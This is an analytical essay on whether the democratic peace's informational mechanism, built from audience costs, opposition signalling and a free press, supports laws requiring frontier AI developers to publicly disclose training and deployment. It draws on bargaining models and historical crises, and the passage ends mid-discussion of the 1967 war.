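# Openness as a signal: how far the democratic peace argument supports mandatory public disclosure of frontier AI training and deployment

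## What is the argument from democratic peace to AI disclosure?

The democratic peace is the finding that democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with one another. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a world of republics would be more peaceful. In 1964, Dean Babst became the first person to test a version of the idea on data. He went through a list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments.

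Political scientists have several explanations for the democratic peace. The informational argument is that open legislatures, free media and opposition parties make it hard for a democratic government to hide its intentions, so rivals misjudge it less often and start fewer wars with it by mistake. Laws passed since 2025 require the companies that build the most powerful AI systems to publish some information about those systems. If openness keeps states from fighting by mistake, it might also make competition over AI less dangerous, which would be a reason for such laws besides consumer protection.

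### What the finding covers

The finding concerns pairs of states. Researchers typically classify each country's government year by year, match the countries into pairs, and check which pairs fought. Two democracies hardly ever fight each other. This doesn't show that democracies are peaceful in general, and the evidence for that broader claim is much weaker. Democracy Action Lab's research review, *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), describes a study by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali of disputes from 1816 to 1976. They found that democracies were no less likely than other regimes to start or join disputes, and that they did start conflicts with non-democracies.

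Even the claim that two democracies don't go to war with each other depends on what one calls a democracy and what one calls a war, so Schultz (2001), in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, writes that there are "few, if any, clear cases" of such wars. The War of 1812 and the Spanish-American War are two of the borderline cases.

Democracies also tend to be rich and to trade with each other, so something other than democracy might explain the peace. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) found that a hidden factor would have to be 47 times more common in pairs of democracies than in other pairs of countries to explain it. By their measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

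That is good evidence that the pattern is no accident, but it doesn't show which feature of democracy causes the peace, a question that Democracy Action Lab regards as unsettled. Bruce Russett thinks the cause is partly cultural, because democracies bring their habits of peaceful compromise to their dealings with each other. John Owen thinks that liberal citizens trust states they recognise as liberal. Erik Gartzke credits capitalism and open finance, and Christopher Layne, who read the diplomatic records of four crises in which democracies nearly fought, credits power and self-interest. Only the informational argument applies to AI disclosure. If France and Britain stay at peace because each sees that the other is also liberal, forcing a company to publish its safety tests would not reproduce the cause of that peace.

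The argument has to rest on the informational mechanism for another reason. The bare finding covers only pairs of democracies, and the rivalry that most worries writers on AI is between the United States and China. The mechanism, if it works, needs only one open state and one attentive rival, since an autocrat can also read foreign newspapers.

### Why uncertainty can cause a war that neither side wants

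War is expensive for both sides, so two governments that knew how a war would end could avoid the expense by settling on similar terms beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments sometimes fight instead, using the example of two players, A and B, dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning it. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that leaves each with more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b, and such deals exist as long as war costs something.

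If each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 gives both that much. The bargain can also fail when the players agree about their relative strength. Suppose both know the odds are even, but A believes fighting would cost B $20 when it would cost B only $5. A offers B $35, thinking B will take anything above $30. But fighting is worth $45 to B, so B rejects the offer and fights.

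Private information is what each side knows about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other side cannot observe. A could ask B for this information, so ignorance alone does not explain war, but B has reasons to misrepresent the answer. A government may get better terms by exaggerating its willingness to fight, or surprise an enemy by hiding its strength. If A softened its demands whenever B said "we will fight", B would say so whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing. Fearon shows that in his model a costless announcement does not change A's demand or the risk of war, setting aside the unusual case in which A picks its demands at random.

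On 21 July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it made little impression in Berlin, where Germany's foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is perhaps closer to the AI case, because the hidden facts were about capability. Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan and made no real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff, who had better intelligence and knew how a decade of reform had changed his army, thought the odds were even. Japan could not simply announce that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it. States also rarely publish their war plans, because an enemy can use them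 to fight better.

Fearon identifies another cause of war, the commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. This can happen even if everyone is fully informed today. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength, but its neighbour may still doubt that the promise will hold in ten years.

### Signals, true and false

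*Cheap talk is* a statement that the sender can make and break without penalty. A used-car owner who says that his car runs well is engaging in cheap talk, because he would say the same if it ran badly. A *costly signal* is a statement or act that an insincere sender would lose too much by copying. If the owner offers to pay for all repairs in the first year, the buyer learns something about the car. The offer is informative even though an honest owner may never have to pay for a repair, because the cost has to fall on the dishonest sender, as Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*.

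*Resolve* is willingness to carry out a threat. A tenant who threatens to leave if the rent goes up has resolve if she really would leave. *Reassurance* means convincing a rival that one will not harm it, as when the owner of a large dog pays for a fence before the neighbours complain. A *misperception* is a false belief about a rival's capabilities or intentions. A shopkeeper acts on a misperception if she cuts her prices because she wrongly thinks the shop opposite is about to cut its own.

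Yoder shows why we should distinguish between signaling resolve and offering reassurance. States can end up in conflict because they underestimate each other's resolve and push too hard, or because they distrust each other even though their goals are compatible. A state in a bargaining contest pretends to be tougher than it is, while a state offering reassurance may be pretending to be friendlier. Yoder concludes that reassurance is systematically harder to make credible. This is a problem for the case for AI disclosure because the informational theory of democracy developed from the study of threats, whereas a developer that publishes its safety tests is mostly trying to show that it can be trusted.

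### Who would disclose what, and to whom

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on transparency in frontier AI, sets the threshold at a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A *training run* is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its numerical parameters, often over weeks or months. It happens before any release, and outsiders may not know it is under way.

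*External deployment* means making a model available to customers or the public. *Internal deployment* means a developer using its own model inside the company, for instance to write software or help build the next model, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that companies will use the most advanced future systems internally first. A disclosure rule that takes effect only at release would then miss the period when a rival most wants information.

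*Public disclosure* is information published for anyone to read, including rivals and foreign governments. *Confidential reporting* is information given only to a regulator or to an assessor bound to secrecy. California requires both. A large developer must publish a report on its website when it releases a new frontier model, but it sends its summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. A foreign government can therefore read the published report but would need spies or a leak to see the summaries.

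### The argument in five premises

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps argues that uncertainty, more than capability, drives miscalculation between rivals in AI. Governments can count missiles, but they cannot easily observe progress in AI, which is contained in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Kreps holds that published evaluations, model disclosures and visible computing use would help governments keep their expectations accurate.

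In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain how a company's secrets could alarm a foreign state. An adversary that believes American AI threatens its survival may be tempted to attack first, even if the belief is false, and it may not distinguish American firms from the American government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts, who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of US state power.

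Add the informational argument to these worries and one gets a case for disclosure laws with five premises:

1. Open institutions make a government's signals believable.
2. Disclosure laws put AI developers, and their governments, under similar institutions.
3. Believable information reduces misperception between rivals.
4. Less misperception makes competition over AI safer.
5. Compulsory publication is the right means, preferable to voluntary openness or to confidential reporting.

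If all five hold, governments have a reason grounded in peace and security to make frontier developers tell the public about their training runs and deployment decisions.

The argument is appealing because, as Schultz remarks about premise 1, institutions that exist to inform voters also inform foreign governments, although nobody designed them to. An AI disclosure law might have the same side effect. But premise 2 is an analogy, and a company has no opposition party waiting to replace it. Premise 3 depends on a rival being able to pick out the important facts from everything published. Premise 4 is open to the commitment problem and to the possibility that a competitor who learns exactly how close the race is will take more risks. Premise 5 is a policy choice, which the other four premises could support without settling.

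The conclusion depends on all five premises, so the following sections test each in turn. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 33% (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Disclosure laws could still be a good idea even if one of the premises were false. California justified its statute by public trust, accountability, competition and the need to warn of serious risks, and did not mention what foreign rivals might believe.

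Few authors state the whole argument, so one has to assemble it from two literatures. Fearon's article and Schultz's book are about states in military crises, and more recent writers on AI policy have borrowed their vocabulary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists public commitments to test AI models as an example of a costly signal. Patell and Guest work out how the United States might signal restraint, mostly through measures aimed at the government. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes of war to AI and puts more weight on commitment problems, which disclosure may do little to solve.

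Kreps comes closest to premises 3 and 4, but she assumes a moderate level of transparency and does not argue for laws to compel it. She also wants AI development to move quickly, to shorten the uncertain period before the most powerful systems arrive. Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks unbridled speed is itself the danger, because companies under pressure already cut corners on safety. A reader could accept all of Kreps's claims about uncertainty and still agree with Brundage about the race.

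## How do open politics make a state's signals believable?

A government will say "we will fight" whether it is ready to fight or bluffing, so a rival needs some other way to tell the difference. Political scientists have suggested three. James Fearon thinks leaders lose support at home if they make a public threat and then back down, so leaders who would back down are more reluctant to make threats. Kenneth Schultz thinks opposition parties give foreigners a second opinion on whether the government means it. Eric Siegel thinks foreigners can learn much of what they want to know from a free press.

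When irresolute governments bluff often, a resolute government's threats are harder to believe. For example, suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a government is resolute. Resolute governments always threaten, and irresolute ones threaten 80% of the time. Out of 100 such governments, 90 threaten, but only 50 of those mean it. A rival who hears a threat should therefore believe it with probability 50/90, or about 0.56, which is hardly more than before. If irresolute governments threaten only 20% of the time, there are 50 genuine threats and 10 bluffs, so the probability rises to 50/60, or about 0.83. In general, if p is the prior probability of resolve and b is the rate at which irresolute governments bluff, a threat raises the probability to p / (p + (1 − p)b).

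The resolute government says the same words in both cases. It becomes more believable because other governments in its position would have kept quiet.

### Audience costs

An *audience cost* is the penalty a leader's own public imposes on her for breaking a public commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side holds on hoping that the other will quit first. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which is larger the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

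A leader who doesn't want to fight does best to back down early, before the political damage from retreating has grown. Each further escalation is therefore evidence that a leader who hasn't backed down would rather fight than retreat. The rival state believes this evidence because a leader who was bluffing would be adding to the damage she'd suffer at home.

Fearon finds that once a crisis has begun, the side whose public would punish a retreat more heavily is always less likely to back down. He also finds that the balance of military power, so far as both sides can observe it, has no direct effect on who backs down. He expects democratic leaders to face heavier punishment for retreating, because voters can remove them at an election without much trouble or danger to themselves. Democracies should therefore be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. He adds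 that this may ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which each state's precautions frighten the other.

### A crisis in three moves

Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, uses a simpler game that makes it easier to see who bluffs and when. Two states, a challenger and a target, both want a good, such as territory. The target holds the good, which is worth 1 to whichever state has it.

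1. The challenger either accepts the status quo or demands the good and threatens force.
2. If there is a threat, the target either concedes the good or resists.
3. If the target resists, the challenger either backs down or stands firm, and standing firm means war.

A challenger that backs down incurs an audience cost, a. War is worth w₁ to the challenger and w₂ to the target, and Schultz assumes both are negative. At the last move, the challenger stands firm only if w₁ > −a, meaning war would hurt it less than a public retreat. The threat is genuine if this condition holds and a bluff otherwise.

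When the target knows w₁, there is no war. It would concede to a genuine threat, because war is worse than losing the good, and it would resist a bluff. The challenger can work this out and makes only genuine threats. (This is peace in the sense that the target gives way. The model has nothing to say about whether the demand was fair.)

When each side knows only its own value for war, some challengers that would never fight make threats anyway, hoping that the target will give in. The target can't be sure which threats are bluffs. If it resists, it wins if the threat is a bluff but ends up at war if the threat is real. A target that would lose 0.5 by fighting does better on average by resisting when it thinks the threat has a 0.56 probability of being real, and by conceding when it thinks the probability is 0.83.

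A bluffer gains 1 if the target concedes and loses a, the audience cost, if the target resists. If bluffers gained on average, more challengers would bluff and targets would resist more often. As long as only some of the challengers that would not fight are bluffing, the target resists with probability 1/(1 + a), at which bluffing brings no average gain or loss. The target therefore resists less often when audience costs are higher.

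The table applies Schultz's formulas to one set of illustrative numbers. The challenger's loss from war is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, and the target's anything between 0 and 1. The second and third columns are shares of all challengers, including those that stay quiet.

| Audience cost | Would fight if resisted | Bluff | Share of threats that are genuine | Target resists a threat | Chance of war |
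|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 17% | 60% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As audience costs rise, threats become more believable and targets resist them less. Bluffs at first become more common, because a target that is readier to concede is more tempting to bluff, and then become less common. The chance of war also rises before it falls, and Schultz shows that this is true of the model in general, not only for numbers like these. So audience costs can make a state's threats more credible without making war less likely.

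Part of the reason is that audience costs change what a government will do. Raising the audience cost from 0.5 to 1 increases the share of challengers who would fight if resisted from a quarter to half, because backing down from a public threat becomes worse for them while war stays just as unpleasant. Fearon suspects that leaders who expect to be in this position will make fewer threats. In Schultz's game they make more, because the target faces no audience cost for conceding and so always gives in to a threat it believes.

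### The opposition party

Quincy Wright argued in his *Study of War* that democracies are at a disadvantage when they threaten autocracies. In his view, critics at home give foreigners reason to doubt that a democratic government will act, while an autocrat can hide such divisions. Schultz calls this view incomplete. He agrees that dissent can undermine a threat but thinks the possibility of dissent makes the remaining threats more convincing.

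Schultz (1998), in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, models a state with two parties, each of which publicly declares whether it supports using force. A foreign rival hears both declarations before deciding how to act, and voters later judge the parties by the outcome. If the likely losses from a war look high for what is at stake, the opposition gains by speaking against it, since voters are uneasy and the policy may well fail. If force looks likely to succeed with few losses, the opposition does better to support it, so that the government can't claim sole credit at the next election.

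The rival learns from the opposition whether fighting would help the government politically. It can believe what it hears because the two parties want opposite things. Each has a reason to reveal what the other would like to hide, so when they agree, they are less likely to be misleading anyone.

Schultz distinguishes two effects of an opposition. The *restraining effect* is that a government bluffs less often if it expects the opposition to expose its weakness. In the example at the start of this section, an opposition might cut the rate of bluffing from 80% to 20%. The *confirmatory effect* is that a threat becomes more credible when the opposition backs it.

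A rival usually learns more from the opposition's support for a threat than from its criticism. The opposition wants the government's job, so it will sometimes criticise even threats that the government intends to carry out. By supporting a threat, it gives up a line of attack and shares the embarrassment if the threat proves empty, so it has little reason to help the government bluff. Suppose, again for illustration, that an opposition supports half of all genuine threats but only 5% of bluffs. If a rival initially believed a threat with probability 0.56, the opposition's support should raise that probability to 0.93 and its criticism should lower it to 0.40, so support changes the rival's belief by more than twice as much.

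How much the opposition's response reveals depends on its habits. If a party backed nearly every threat out of patriotism, other states would learn very little from its support and a great deal from its rare criticism.

Ramsay (2004), in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, objects that Schultz assumes the opposition can send a costly signal but doesn't explain where the cost comes from. An opposition party has no army to mobilise and no treaty to sign, so its support could be just cheap talk. In Ramsay's own model, the opposition can only endorse the incumbent or decline to, and an endorsement affects payoffs, including its own, only by changing what people believe.

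Ramsay's solution is that the opposition must send the same message to two audiences. Both domestic parties know how competently the incumbent would manage a war, which the foreign rival wants to know before it makes an offer and voters want to know before they vote. Endorsing the incumbent may get the country a better offer, but it also makes the incumbent look good to voters. Criticism may win the opposition votes but lead to a worse offer. An opposition that cares about both office and the national interest therefore has to weigh votes against the offer. If it cared only about office, it would always criticise, and the rival could ignore it.

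Ramsay's example is the Berlin blockade of 1948, which began shortly after Thomas Dewey won the Republican nomination to run against President Truman. The Truman administration repeatedly sent Robert Lovett, the under-secretary of state, to Dewey's senior advisers to make sure Dewey endorsed its handling of the crisis. Truman's officials evidently thought Soviet leaders were listening to Dewey.

### The free press

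Siegel argued in a 1997 conference paper, which Schultz summarises, that a free press can inform outsiders about a state's military capabilities, its policy preferences and the extent of domestic opposition to the government. Foreign officials have some reason to believe these reports because the government doesn't control what journalists publish. In Siegel's argument the information may never have been private, whereas Fearon's theory is about a leader who has private information and finds a way to prove it.

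Schultz represents this in his game by assuming that the target knows the challenger's value for war. In the first row of the table, where the audience cost is 0.5, the quarter of challengers that would fight still threaten, and the target now concedes to all of them. The 17% that were bluffing no longer threaten, and the chance of war falls from 17% to zero. Unlike higher audience costs, full transparency can only reduce the risk of war in this model.

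Schultz compares a target that knows nothing about the challenger's value for war with one that knows it perfectly, but newspapers never provide perfect knowledge. He says it would be more appealing in theory to give the target an imprecise estimate and study what happens as it improves, but he couldn't get useful predictions from that model. His result therefore doesn't show whether going from a little information to somewhat more also lowers the risk of war.

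The press also plays a part in audience costs, because voters can't punish a bluff they never hear about. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that leaders have every reason to hide their failures and that an opposition can't reach the public through media the government controls. On their view, a leader has to tie her hands twice, first by letting an independent press develop and then by making the public threat.

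Potter and Baum are less confident that real newspapers do this job. Reporters depend on officials for much of their foreign news and often repeat the official version, especially early in a conflict, when the public knows least. If the press only passed on what the government said, a leader caught bluffing would have little to fear from voters, and her threats would be less credible as a result. They conclude that democratic leaders may well signal more credibly than others, but that the effect is probably limited and varies from case to case.

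### Does democracy inform rivals or constrain leaders?

An older explanation of why democracies might avoid war comes from Kant, who thought that a ruler who bears none of the burdens of war will start one easily, while citizens who have to bear them will be more careful. Modern versions add that a democratic leader who loses a war is likely to lose office too, and that power in a democracy is divided among people who can veto the use of force. Schultz calls this the institutional constraints view. On this view, democratic leaders are less willing to fight, whereas on the informational view they may be as willing as other leaders, but their intentions are easier to judge.

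Both views are compatible with democracies fighting fewer wars, so counting wars can't show which is right. Schultz looked instead at how the target of a threat reacts. If democratic leaders have especially much to lose from war, a target has more reason to suspect a bluff and should resist democracies more often, whereas if democracies bluff less, a target should resist them less often. In the table's third row, adding 0.5 to every loss the challenger could suffer from war raises the chance of resistance from 33% to 40% and lowers the chance of war from 25% to 20%. Schultz's data on past disputes support the informational view, though how far to trust that result depends on the historical evidence.

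The two explanations can both be true. In *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, Shea, Teo and Levy (2014) argue that an opposition can limit what a government is able to do as well as reveal what it wants to do. Their model assumes that the opposition controls some political resources and uses them to pull policy towards its partisan interests. They apply it to the Quasi-War of 1798 between the United States and France. When a legislature refuses to fund a war, a rival state learns something about the government, and the war also becomes harder to fight.

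If democracies keep the peace mainly because someone can stop their leaders from going to war, AI laws would need to give someone a similar power to stop AI developers, and requiring disclosure would not be enough.

### Why would voters punish a sensible bluff?

The audience cost theory depends on voters punishing leaders who are caught bluffing. But bluffing is sometimes the best strategy, and Schultz points out that it isn't obvious why voters would hold it against a leader. A leader who backs down may have tried something reasonable and then avoided a pointless war.

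Fearon argues that voters punish a leader who backs down because they care about national honour. This fits many historical cases, but it treats the punishment as a matter of preference. Alastair Smith suggests instead that voters take a retreat as a sign of incompetence, since a competent leader would have found it worthwhile to carry out the threat. Schultz replies that this doesn't explain why voters should think worse of a leader who threatened and retreated than of one who never threatened. In a model by Smith and Alexandra Guisinger, voters restore the country's reputation for honesty by removing a leader who has bluffed. This works only if foreigners attach the reputation to the leader rather than the country; otherwise, voters gain nothing by removing her, and the audience cost disappears.

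Voters arguably also benefit from being known to punish retreats, because their leader then gets her way more often. But the punishment comes after the crisis, when it may no longer do them any good.

*Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* (2024) models citizens who decide in advance how likely a leader is to keep her job after staying out of a crisis, settling one or going to war. The best rule for citizens always makes a leader who starts a crisis and settles it less likely to keep her job than one who stayed out. This discourages her from starting crises when her prospects are poor.

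Whether voters should also prefer a leader who fights to one who settles depends on how much the two sides would lose in a war. When their combined losses would be very large, the best rule for voters is to punish settling more than fighting. This gets the country better offers, and war never happens. When the losses would be smaller, the best rule is to treat a leader who settles more favorably than one who fights, because leaders don't bear the full losses from the wars they start and need some discouragement. So Fearon's voters can be rational, but only in some circumstances, and the model still rests on the assumption that they will stick to the rule once the crisis has passed.

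### What the mechanisms need

Leaders face audience costs only if an audience can punish them. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, sets out three requirements: people at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must think it worse to threaten and back down than never to have threatened, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is in danger. None of these requires elections. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not control, and Argentina's junta ousted three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, used his control of the intelligence services to find opponents before they could organise. Weeks argues that most autocracies are closer to the Soviet case than to Hussein's, which would make a powerful and visible audience more important than democracy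 itself.

Schultz's mechanism requires a competitor with its own information and a motive to contradict the government. Opposition parties often have both, because they sit in the legislature, have usually held office before and hope to hold it again. Even an independent body can't confirm anything if it knows only what the government chooses to tell it. A well-informed body can't either if it shares the government's interest in being believed.

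Finally, the listener must be able to tell who speaks for the state. In Schultz's model this is easy, because there are only two speakers and the rival knows which of them commands the army. In a real democracy, ministers, legislators, generals and newspapers all talk at once, and whether foreign governments have managed to sort them out is a historical question. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Cairo Radio relayed every speech but the first by Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, and none by the prime minister, Anthony Eden, according to a complaint Lord Salisbury made in Parliament the following year. This shows that Egypt was listening for British dissent, though a propaganda station's choice of speeches is weak evidence of what Egypt's leaders concluded from them.

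All of these models are about threats, and their mechanisms don't automatically apply to reassurance. Voters who punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not punish her for breaking a promise of restraint, particularly if the attack succeeds. In Schultz's model, the opposition's support convinces a rival that the government is ready to use force, which is unlikely to reassure the rival. Siegel's mechanism adapts most easily, since a journalist can report either that a government plans to attack or that it has no such plan. But a rival worried about next year's plans will also want to know what consequences the government would face if it changed its mind.

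## Does the historical record show that openness improves signalling?

The best-known statistical evidence for premise 1 is still Schultz's 1999 study of how countries respond to threats. Schultz found that they resist threats from democracies less often, as we would expect if democracies bluff less. Researchers have since raised doubts about his data, audience costs, and whether more information helps a rival at all.

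### How targets answered democratic threats

Schultz took his cases from the Correlates of War project, which catalogues disputes since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. He used the 1,654 disputes from 1816 to 1980 for which he had enough data. The initiator is the state that took the first military step. He counted a target as resisting if it took any military step in response, and about half of targets took none. He classed a state as democratic if it scored above 6 on a scale from −10 (wholly autocratic) to 10 (wholly democratic). About a quarter of the initiators qualified.

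Countries may resist a neighbour more readily than a distant state, or fight harder over territory than over a policy. He therefore held constant each side's power, whether the two shared a border or an alliance, and what the initiator wanted. The table gives his estimates of the chance that a non-democratic target resists when a neighbour that is not its ally demands a change of policy.

| Initiator and target | Non-democratic initiator | Democratic initiator |
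|---|---|---|
| Major power against major power | 34% | 26% |
| Major power against minor power | 34% | 25% |
| Minor power against major power | 42% | 33% |
| Minor power against minor power | 43% | 34% |

When the challenging state is a democracy, the chance of a military response falls by eight or nine percentage points, or about a quarter. For a minor power challenging another minor power, being a democracy has the same effect as being a major power, with either one cutting the chance of resistance from 43% to 34%. Whether the target was also a democracy made no detectable difference. This fits the informational argument, which requires only one open state, better than it fits theories about democracies trusting each other.

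These figures leave out 250 disputes during the two world wars. Schultz excluded them after noticing that targets responded less often in those years (41% of the time, against 62% otherwise). When he includes them, the estimated effect shrinks by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. He suspected that states already at war were avoiding a second fight, but controlling for this didn't remove the difference.

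There is a case for leaving out the world wars, and the effect appears separately in 1816–1913 and 1946–1980. But he chose to exclude them after looking at the data, so the result needs support from other data before anyone relies on it.

### Did democracies pick easier targets?

Democratic leaders have much to lose from a war, so they might threaten only countries that are likely to give in, perhaps so they can show voters an easy victory. Targets would then resist democracies less often even if democracies were no better at showing their intentions.

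Schultz replied by comparing how each target responded to different challengers, for example whether France resisted democracies less often than it resisted other states. If democracies had merely picked timid countries, their advantage should have disappeared in this comparison. It fell by 30%, from 0.40 to 0.28 on the scale he used, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The second estimate is also uncertain. The first had a standard error of 0.16, and if the second was no more precise, it is less than two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for significance. The comparison also accounts only for country traits that stay constant throughout the period. A democracy that threatened France only when the French army was busy elsewhere would still look like a good signaller. Schultz accepts that he cannot rule this out.

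Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, raised a more basic objection. They found few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind, in the data sets that researchers most often use for this question. Schultz's measure would record no resistance if a patrol boat fired on a foreign trawler and the trawler's government only sent a letter of protest, even though nobody had made a threat or given in to one. Schultz reports that the initiator demanded nothing in about 27% of his cases, but says dropping them doesn't affect the result.

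Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* avoids this problem with a list of 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. Downes and Sechser found that democracies' threats on this list succeeded no more often than other states' threats. In 2017, researchers who had corrected errors in the older dispute data concluded that regime type made no difference in that data either, and that earlier findings might be largely due to poor coding.

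A success rate is an imperfect measure of credibility, because a state that knows others will believe it may demand more. If democracies make bigger demands, they could be more credible and still succeed no more often than other states. That might explain the result from Sechser's list, but it gives no reason to accept a finding that disappears in the corrected data.

Another weakness, which Weeks identified, is that the comparison treats all autocracies alike. When she separated them by type, she found that targets resisted threats from democracies about as often as threats from most kinds of autocracy. Personal dictatorships were among the exceptions, and targets resisted their threats more often. So some of democracy's apparent advantage may be a disadvantage of dictators whom nobody at home can punish.

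### Do publics punish empty threats?

Other researchers have looked for audience costs directly, mostly by asking voters. In 2007 Michael Tomz published an experiment that many later studies have adapted. He told more than a thousand Americans about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to push back the invader and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who made the empty threat, although the invasion ended the same way.

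*The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* reports that the basic finding, that people disapprove of leaders who back down, held when the experiment was repeated in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The effect was weakest in India, and in the United States it was less than half as large as in the original experiment.

The penalty for backing down also persists across party lines, at least in surveys. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that Americans of both parties punished Donald Trump, Barack Obama and an unnamed president for backing down. But a president could reduce the damage by explaining that backing down was in the national interest.

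Most of these experiments concern threats, whereas an AI developer or government offering reassurance is promising restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested both. Some respondents read about a president who threatened to intervene in a conflict and didn't, and others read about one who promised to stay out and then went in. The president lost support either way, but lost more by failing to carry out the threat. A public promise of restraint therefore carries some audience cost, though apparently less than a threat does.

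It isn't clear why respondents react this way. If they were worried about their country's reputation, they shouldn't mind when a foreign leader backs down, but *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports that Americans disapproved of foreign leaders who did. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argue that some people object to the threat itself because they dislike belligerence, and that the usual experiments may exaggerate how much the public cares about consistency.

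Survey respondents are also told explicitly that the president broke his word, whereas real leaders take care to avoid breaking their word so clearly. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of audience costs. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to commit them to a particular action. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". A leader who has been vague can later say that the other side didn't quite cross the line, or that the response he had in mind was something like boycotting the Olympic Games.

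Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to fight. Where the public did punish leaders, it usually already wanted a hard line, so it is hard to tell anger about a broken threat from anger about a weak policy. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence of audience costs.

The absence of punishment is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because leaders who expect voters to punish an empty threat will avoid making one. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (American Journal of Political Science, 2018) addresses this problem by modelling how often leaders would threaten, back down and fight at each level of audience cost, then finding the levels that best fit the record of disputes for 125 countries. The estimates are only as good as the model, though,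 and they measure something other than audience costs if leaders don't think about those costs at all.

Audience costs also have to be visible from abroad. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian governments don't understand democratic threats as the theory requires, and in a 2021 study Americans thought democracies were more likely than other states to back down. Most experimenters have questioned only citizens of the country making the threat. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) set out to fill this gap in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* by studying the public in the target country.

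In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) cite a good deal of evidence that audience costs exist, but find less evidence that these costs are usually large enough to commit a leader to fighting. Hoshiro's (2025) review, *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory: Correlations, Mechanisms, and Scientific Realism*, makes a similar distinction in its subtitle, between showing that two things are correlated and showing how one produces the other.

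The size of the penalty matters because a weak one doesn't stop irresolute governments from bluffing. In the model that Sawada and colleagues use, war is then more likely than if governments had shown their resolve by spending money up front, for instance on deploying troops.

### When openness made crises worse

Even if open politics gives a rival more information, the rival may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord (1999) studied seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969, in which they judged that neither side wanted war. Four ended in war anyway. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Too Much Information*, they concluded that openness often made matters worse. They found its effect on the First World War unclear, and in one crisis they thought secrecy had helped ease tensions.

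Their clearest example is the 1967 war between Israel, which was open, and Egypt, which was not. In mid-May the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved troops into the Sinai peninsula and told the United Nations force there to leave. On 22 May he announced he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had said for ten years that it would treat such a closure as an act of war.

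So Israel's official position was clear, but Nasser could also read many other things about Israel. The press gave prominence to the most warlike remarks by Israeli leaders and also reported that Israelis disagreed about what to do. The disagreement was real, and at the end of May the Israeli cabinet decided to wait. Finel and Lord argue that Nasser was overwhelmed by this noise and could find support in it for whatever he already believed. He assumed that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain, but Israel attacked on 5 June.

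The reports of Israeli division in May could have misled Nasser even though they were accurate, because a cabinet that is still arguing can change its mind, and this one did. On 1 June opposition parties joined a government of national unity, the kind of signal a rival should take seriously under Schultz's theory. Nasser seems to have done so, since he later said he had warned his commanders on 2 June to expect an attack within days, but by then he would have found it very hard to retreat.

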